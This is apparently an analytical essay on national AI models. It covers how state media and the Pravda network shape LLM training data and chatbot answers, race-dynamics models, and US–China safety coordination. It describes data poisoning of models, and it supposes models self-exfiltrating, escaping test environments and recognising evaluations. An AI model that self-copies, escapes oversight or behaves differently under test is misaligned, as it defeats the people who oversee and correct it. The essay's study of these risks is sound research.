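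Waight, Yang and colleagues published the most thorough study of the training route, *State media control influences large language models*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages.

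Each pair of documents received a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on how many sequences of five consecutive words they shared. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two 500-word documents would reach that score if they shared one passage of just over 100 words.

About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese pages and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

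Companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same text in commercial models. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from other Chinese web pages.

Researchers also trained Llama 2 further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were almost 80 per cent of the time more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models, because Llama 2's original training data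 contained little Chinese and the articles came at the end of pretraining.

### Differences by language and press freedom

If state media affect a model mainly through one language, the same question should get different answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine people judge them without knowing which language each answer came from. For questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For other questions, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

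The effect therefore falls mainly on people who use the state's language, including those abroad. It can also spread to similar writing systems, probably because they share some tokens. Training Llama 2 on the scripted articles, which were in simplified Chinese, also changed its answers in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and to a lesser extent in Japanese.

The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government compared with their answers in English. The models in the paper are now old, but *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

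This comparison alone cannot show the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ in other ways, such as how much text their languages have online, and ordinary people there may also avoid criticising the government. The Chinese experiments make state media a likely part of the explanation. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence foreign models this way, but they expect governments to try.

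### Who is left in the crawl

State media are a small part of the English web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that the websites of state-owned and state-funded outlets supplied 0.36 per cent of the English pages in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. The share of these state media pages that came from outlets whose editors answer to a government rose from 39 to 93 per cent, while pages from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC almost disappeared.

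Multiplying the two figures shows that government-controlled outlets supplied only slightly more of all English pages in 2025 (about 0.18 per cent) than in 2013 (about 0.14 per cent). The main change is that independent broadcasters have recently blocked crawlers, which also removes them from the data of any developer that respects opt-outs. The controlled group includes Voice of America and other broadcasters funded by the US government, because the database behind the study reclassified them in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

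In small languages, state outlets can be a major source of text. They supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen ones and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. They also supply 6.8 per cent of the Māori pages, but those all come from independent broadcasters, so a high share is not always a sign of propaganda. A high share does mean that one or two newsrooms can greatly influence how a model writes about politics in that language.

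### The Pravda network

The clearest case of suspected manipulation is the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 websites that republish and translate pro-Kremlin material. In early 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. UNITED24 Media reported that seven of the ten linked to Pravda articles.

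An academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower figure that April. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution about the claim.

All 34 citations of Pravda came in reply to the ten narrower questions, such as whether Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a retreat once used by Hitler, and none in reply to the three about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages.

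### Why the rates differ so much

NewsGuard normally asks about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Alyukov's group asked only neutral questions. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

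Timing may also have helped the chatbots. Five of the academics' questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been online for weeks by then, so a chatbot that searched for one of those claims could find NewsGuard's correction.

Tests from 2026 show how much the results depend on the choice of questions. NewsGuard reports that Claude repeated recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' questions (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*). With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported the claims and 52 per cent refuted them, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site.

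The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation, deliberately tested chatbots on data voids. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude and Mistral's chatbot each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 per cent of answers. This includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral's chatbot, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent.

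| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, ten chatbots | Pravda claims | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, four chatbots | Neutral questions, some on well-known claims | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, Claude | Recent claims, typical users' questions | 15% |
| Demos, five models | Claims by one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, Claude and Mistral | Claims without mainstream coverage | 70–71%, including answers with warnings |

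These figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda, because nobody knows how often people ask such questions. The risk seems low for well-covered subjects, but it is much higher for something like the alleged capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, which mainstream outlets had not covered because, according to GDI, it had not happened. GDI asked Mistral's chatbot about the capture eight times, and the chatbot sometimes confirmed it and sometimes found no evidence for it.

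### Gaps or manipulation?

The academics treat data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation, but a propagandist can create a void by inventing an event. Reliable outlets won't have reported it, so a search will find only the invented version. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material on almost any subject. However, the Pravda network published 6.3 million articles in 2025, so it would fill many gaps even without targeting them.

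Better evidence of intent now exists for another Russian operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. They describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-like sites, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). At least three sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents are weaker evidence of success because, as Alyukov's group points out, propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

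The chatbot tests are also weak evidence about training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it has found the article through a search, and its weights may contain nothing from the network. Mezha reports that NewsGuard itself blamed live search for a rise in its general measure of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods, from 18 to 35 per cent in the year to August 2025. Testing the same models with search turned off would help to separate the effects of search from those of training.

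Pravda text could still enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources, and most developers train on Wikipedia. A large training set offers little protection, because researchers have found that a small, roughly fixed number of planted documents can affect models of very different sizes.

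### Is a national model a defence?

Tilde, a Latvian company, has tried to reduce the amount of Russian propaganda in its model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 30 billion weights and was trained from scratch for 34 European languages. Tilde removed the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions. It then sorted the remaining Russian-language text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

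Filtering by topic is crude. It removes propaganda about the war, but also anything Russian exiles have written against the war and Russian-language writing by gay people about their own lives. It leaves in text on the same topics in Latvian or English. The published benchmarks cover grammar, comprehension, knowledge and translation, so they don't show whether the filter changed the model's political answers. Blocking websites is more precise but misses copies. If Russian state text has spread as widely as the Chinese text in CulturaX, most of it is on sites that aren't on any sanctions list.

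Only a developer that trains from scratch can filter all the training text in this way. Even a model trained on carefully filtered text is exposed to the unfiltered material again once it can search the web. In GDI's test, France's Mistral presented false or contested claims as true more often than Claude did, so a European developer does not necessarily handle such material better.

Blocking sites from search is possible for any model, foreign or national, but GDI's small trial suggests that it is not enough. Blocking 191 sites reduced the number of Claude's answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the sites' claims did not fall noticeably (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites had repeated the claims.

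Giving the model sources from several sides also has mixed results. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country owned various disputed territories. State media articles from one claimant moved the answers towards that country, especially if the articles were in English. Articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but less likely to agree with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the reference.

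The same control over data lets a government add its own propaganda, for example by giving its state broadcaster's archive extra weight in training. A government could also delete topics such as corruption or strikes, just as Latvia's developers deleted topics where they expected Russian lies. China already requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as Pan and Xu explain. For a Turkmen speaker, an American model with some Turkmen state media in its training data may well be less biased than one that the Turkmen government built.

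### What outsiders could check

A researcher with the full training data can search it for wording from known state articles and count the copies, as Waight's group did with CulturaX. They can also see which websites and topics the developer removed, and train small models with and without the suspect text to compare their answers. Most of this is possible for Apertus because its developers published their data pipeline.

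Outsiders can learn much less from open weights alone. They can test whether a model completes phrases from state media. If it does, that suggests the phrases were in its training data, but it doesn't show how many copies there were or who put them there. The training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires would miss most copied text because it is scattered across many small sites.

To check for this influence in web search, outsiders would need a record of the pages a chatbot read for each answer and the list of sites its developer blocks. The links under an answer are an incomplete record. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to infer the sources from the wording of the answers.

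## Would separate AI systems make safety coordination harder?

The split between American and Chinese AI makes safety coordination harder, because those two countries have developers close enough to race each other. Dozens of weaker national models probably add little to the risk of mass deaths or of people permanently losing control of AI. That could change if a third country or a coalition got near the frontier.

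### How division could raise the risk

An agreement to limit dangerous AI development needs the consent of everyone who could make it fail. This gets harder with more governments, because two have one relationship to manage and ten have 45. For now, nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of them. It would also need to include the countries that host large data centres, because a company could otherwise move its training abroad. National data centres may therefore complicate an agreement more than national models do.

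A rival also gives a developer reason to be less cautious. In the simple model in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the capability of the best models advances separately from the highest capability that developers can handle safely. When model capability is about to overtake that limit, a developer should wait, but may not want to if a rival is three months behind. Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

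Governments may also test for different things. Chinese regulators check chatbots for forbidden political content, while the American testing centre CAISI has checked DeepSeek's models for Chinese government narratives. A model could pass one test and fail the other, and neither result would show whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Rivalry also gives developers a reason to hide accidents. If a Chinese company caught its model copying itself to outside machines, telling the Americans would reveal how capable the model was and might invite sanctions. If the company stayed quiet, an American company that used similar training methods would miss a useful warning.

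Evaluators can lose access to foreign models, as Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did in June, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. Access is even harder for Chinese evaluators, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Evaluators outside China have better access to Chinese models, because anyone can download and test the leading open-weight ones.

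### The safety case for several systems

Some people think a world with several independent AI developers would be safer. If one company or government had the only powerful AI, nobody else could check its mistakes or resist its abuses. A single system's flaws would also affect everyone who used it.

Having more separate AI systems lowers the risk of disasters that require every system to fail, but raises the risk of disasters that a single failure can cause. Suppose four banks each use an AI model to detect fraud, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of missing a new kind of attack. If the models fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is about six in a million. If all four banks use the same model, it is 5 per cent. Now suppose a single model escaping human control is enough for a disaster. If each of four models independently has a 5 per cent chance of escaping, the total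 risk is about 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one model.

National models are less varied than their number suggests, because most of them adapt Llama, Qwen or a few other base models and probably share many of their flaws. This similarity may also encourage racing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. By that reasoning, a model trained from scratch adds more safety than another version of Llama, though even Apertus, which was trained from scratch, learned from much the same web pages as its competitors.

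More developers could mean more people who know how to examine a model, but a country can get this benefit without a national model. Britain built one of the world's leading testing institutes without having a frontier model of its own.

The remaining hope is that middle powers with their own AI would have enough standing to demand limits. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, writes that such countries are unlikely to lead the AI revolution but can still "introduce a lot of friction". He is thinking mostly of regulation. The Netherlands can withhold chip-making machines and the EU can close a large market, and neither needs a good language model to do so. A weak national model probably adds little to a country's influence, except that it makes the country less afraid of being cut off when it objects.

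### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical argument that more developers could increase risk. It models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI.

1. Each team gets a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
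3. The team with the highest score wins, where the score is capability minus safety.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and both choose a safety level of 0.5, their scores are 0.2 and −0.1. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the weaker team cuts its safety level to 0.1, its score rises to 0.3, so it wins and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

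How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing. A safe win is worth 1 to the team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't care which team wins safely if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ on average. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

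s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table shows the results when µ is 1.

| Teams | Disaster when e = 1 | Disaster when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Adding teams raises the danger here because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners still helps it just as much. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger a great deal, as does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more than corner-cutting.

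The result can change when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. The chance rises to 17 per cent for ten teams, because competition is then fierce enough that even strong teams take risks. Adding teams therefore reduces the danger only when skill matters a lot and there are not already too many teams.

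In this model, teams learning their own capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, and µ and e both at 1, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

### Do weak national models count as teams?

A third version, in which every team knows the others' capabilities, is the most relevant to national models. The strongest team always wins, and it takes more care when its lead is larger. Its safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

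If e is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap between them is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.2 doesn't change that chance. But a third team at 0.8 shrinks the gap between the top two to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90 per cent. Apertus resembles the team at 0.2, while the $500 billion laboratory that Anton Leicht proposed would try to be the one at 0.8. By this argument, a national project would add to the danger only if it succeeded in reaching the frontier.

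Armstrong and colleagues still find that extra teams raise the danger in this version, because they draw every team's capability from the same range, so any newcomer might be among the most capable. That assumption does not fit Apertus, which took about a fifteenth as much computation to build as a typical leading model. Most national projects also could not win by skipping safety measures. If the Swiss team had skipped all of them, it would have saved a small part of its budget and still been far behind.

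The claim that only the winner can do harm is less certain. A weak model can help a criminal, and some national models have been easier to misuse than the best foreign ones. But criminals can already download stronger open-weight models and remove their safeguards. A national model would add much to this danger only if it were the most capable one available for some harmful task, such as designing a virus.

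Being slightly behind may be more dangerous than being far behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to what their opponents had just done. They were playing a simplified game, so the result only suggests how governments might behave. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor who learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Singapore behaves more like the competitor that gives up, since it adapts other people's models and does not try to win. South Korea is harder to classify because it has lowered the target for its model contest while starting a separate frontier programme.

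A careful new developer might even help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that past a certain number of firms, companies race even when they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers can then make everyone better off, and sometimes "cautious public entry" can too. But a government laboratory near the frontier would have to stay cautious even as it fell behind its rivals, and Leicht's plan aims to avoid falling behind.

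The race between the United States and China fits the 2013 model much better. DeepSeek's researchers thought they were only three to six months behind, and both governments treat the other's lead as a threat. The model's assumption of a single finish line is still doubtful, because companies keep releasing better AI systems and can change their own behaviour between releases.

### Can rivals slow down by themselves?

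The result may be quite different when rivals can observe and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the better of the two firms' AI models gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

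Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. When racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year, both firms do better by both slowing down than by both racing.

Fudenberg and Koh find that whether firms race depends on the level of risk. At low risk, they race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, only restraint lasts, even without government enforcement, because a leader has little to gain from breaking away if its rival will respond by racing, and both could lose everything.

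The two models also differ on secrecy. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability encourages risk-taking, but Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one could build a large lead before the other noticed. Their version seems closer to present-day AI, in which companies release new models every few months. This gives American and Chinese developers a reason to be open with each other about what they have built.

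Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to firms. Much depends on whether both governments believe the risk is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes four outcomes for two states that can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause.

| Outcome | What the two states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
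| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control of AI would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat | The feared cost is high, but being overtaken is also frightening |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower sees a chance to overtake and fears disaster less |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are nearly level and fear each other more than disaster |

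The American and Chinese developers are close enough that the last outcome is a serious worry. A treaty would help most in the "trust" case, where both sides want to pause and lack only the assurance that the other will too. It would do little to persuade a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Neither of these two-player models includes smaller countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a two-player race, lists private companies and smaller states as missing. That omission hardly matters for most national AI models, but a third frontier power would have to trust two rivals instead of one.

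Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a more pessimistic result with three laboratories. If they raced, they would go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the numbers. If one laboratory slowed down alone, its rivals would only partly match the slowdown.

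This is a problem for any purely American agreement. In September 2026, the chip company Nvidia and five American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and no Chinese company signed it. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, though the audits could still make each model somewhat safer.

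Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the cooperative pace if they all published every discovery at once, since none could then get ahead. China's open-weight releases are a small step in that direction, but they come after a delay and omit much of the training method, and the leading American companies do not reciprocate.

### What the international bodies have produced

Governments have set up several forums that could deal with these problems. Most of them produce knowledge, and none can stop a developer.

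| Body or talks | Who takes part | What it produces | What is missing or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Founded by nine countries, including the United States, and the EU, without China | Joint tests and advice on methods | Any right to demand access to a model |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries, including China | A regular review of the evidence | Policy recommendations, and test results that companies keep private |
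| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, and all UN members in the dialogue | An annual report and an annual meeting | Military AI and binding rules |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, led by China | A forum centred on developing countries | The United States and its leading developers |
| US–China talks | The two governments | A dialogue and an incident channel | When to send an alert, and what happens next |

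The network, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has done the most practical work. In one joint exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also found that using a language model to grade the answers was not always a reliable substitute for human review.

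This exercise is good evidence that separate countries can do safety work better together, because no single institute could easily have checked all ten languages. But it was easier to arrange because both models had published weights. Testing an unreleased American model would have required its developer's permission. The United States is also missing from the published list of participants.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", and the group now concentrates on how to measure what models do. Governments that dislike talk of AI safety may stay in the group because of this narrower aim, since governments can agree on how to test whether a model helps with hacking without agreeing on what to do about the result.

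The International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives governments a shared account of the evidence. The second edition came out in February 2026, with advisers from China but without the backing of the United States. It found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes test results less trustworthy in every country, so the finding is as useful to a Chinese regulator as to a British one. But companies know the most about the newest models, and the report can't compel them to reveal what their own tests found.

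The United States has also opposed the UN's work on AI. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the UN scientific panel's 40 members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and their report informs a global dialogue scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Most participating countries have no frontier developer. The dialogue lets them state their goals for AI, but their ability to achieve those goals is limited without willing American leadership.

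China, by contrast, has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 other nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. The organization covers both safety and access to technology, and many members probably care more about access. If the United States insists that its partners stay out, the two groups of countries could develop separate test standards. Kazakhstan's membership in both groups could then be useful, because its officials would at least know what each was doing.

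Froman writes that the United States no longer engages seriously in most multilateral work on AI safety standards, and that a patchwork of national rules is forming instead. The American refusal is a political choice rather than a result of separate national models, since Washington helped found the network when its AI industry was just as far ahead.

### Washington and Beijing

Direct talks with China are the main exception to the American retreat. The two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but achieved little. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials then met in New York before the September summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to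 open AI incident reporting channel*.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words but called the technology AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the working-level contacts mattered. The two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

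The governments have not published the most important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, an official who hears that a model has briefly escaped its test environment has to decide whether to tell a rival, and most officials would probably wait.

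Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out larger hopes before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he emphasised an agreement that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

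The new agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 statement, while Bessent announced the new agreement in a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Human involvement may not make decisions safer if, for example, one person approves a hundred targets in an hour.

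The talks show that technological separation does not have to prevent contact. The Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. Still, rivalry reduces what either side will offer. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

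### What rivals can share

Incident reports are the easiest place to start, because a useful warning can leave out most secrets. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment, for example, its developer could say what the agent did, which safeguard failed and how the staff noticed, without revealing the model's weights or training methods. Governments could also agree on a short list of events that always require a report, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside machine.

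The channel would still work only if officials answered it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who exchange minor reports every month are more likely to trust one another with a serious one. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for this "habit of talking".

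Test methods are almost as easy to share. Countries could run the same procedure on their own models and compare the results, which would partly make up for evaluators' lack of access to foreign models. They should keep some of the questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and make it score misleadingly well. They would also have to withhold details of any dangerous ability they discovered. For example, they could share a method for measuring whether a model can help design a pathogen, but not the model's successful answers, which terrorists could use.

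Checking a promise to limit training is much harder. South Korea's dispute over Upstage suggests one method. A developer would save regular checkpoints of its model, and an inspector would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they produced nearly the same weights. If the developer had falsified 5 stretches out of 100, an inspector who reran 20 of the 100, chosen at random, would catch at least one falsified stretch about 68 per cent of the time. But this would use a fifth as much computing as the training itself, and it could not detect a second model trained secretly elsewhere. Inspectors would also need to know where the large stocks of chips were and roughly what they were being used for.

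Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing frontier AI development. Smaller countries could do some of this work. Singapore has led a joint test, belongs to the American-led Pax Silica group and has built a public model on Qwen. It could host a secure laboratory where American and Chinese engineers test inspection methods on a model that neither side minds revealing. A modest national model like SEA-LION would be good enough for these tests.
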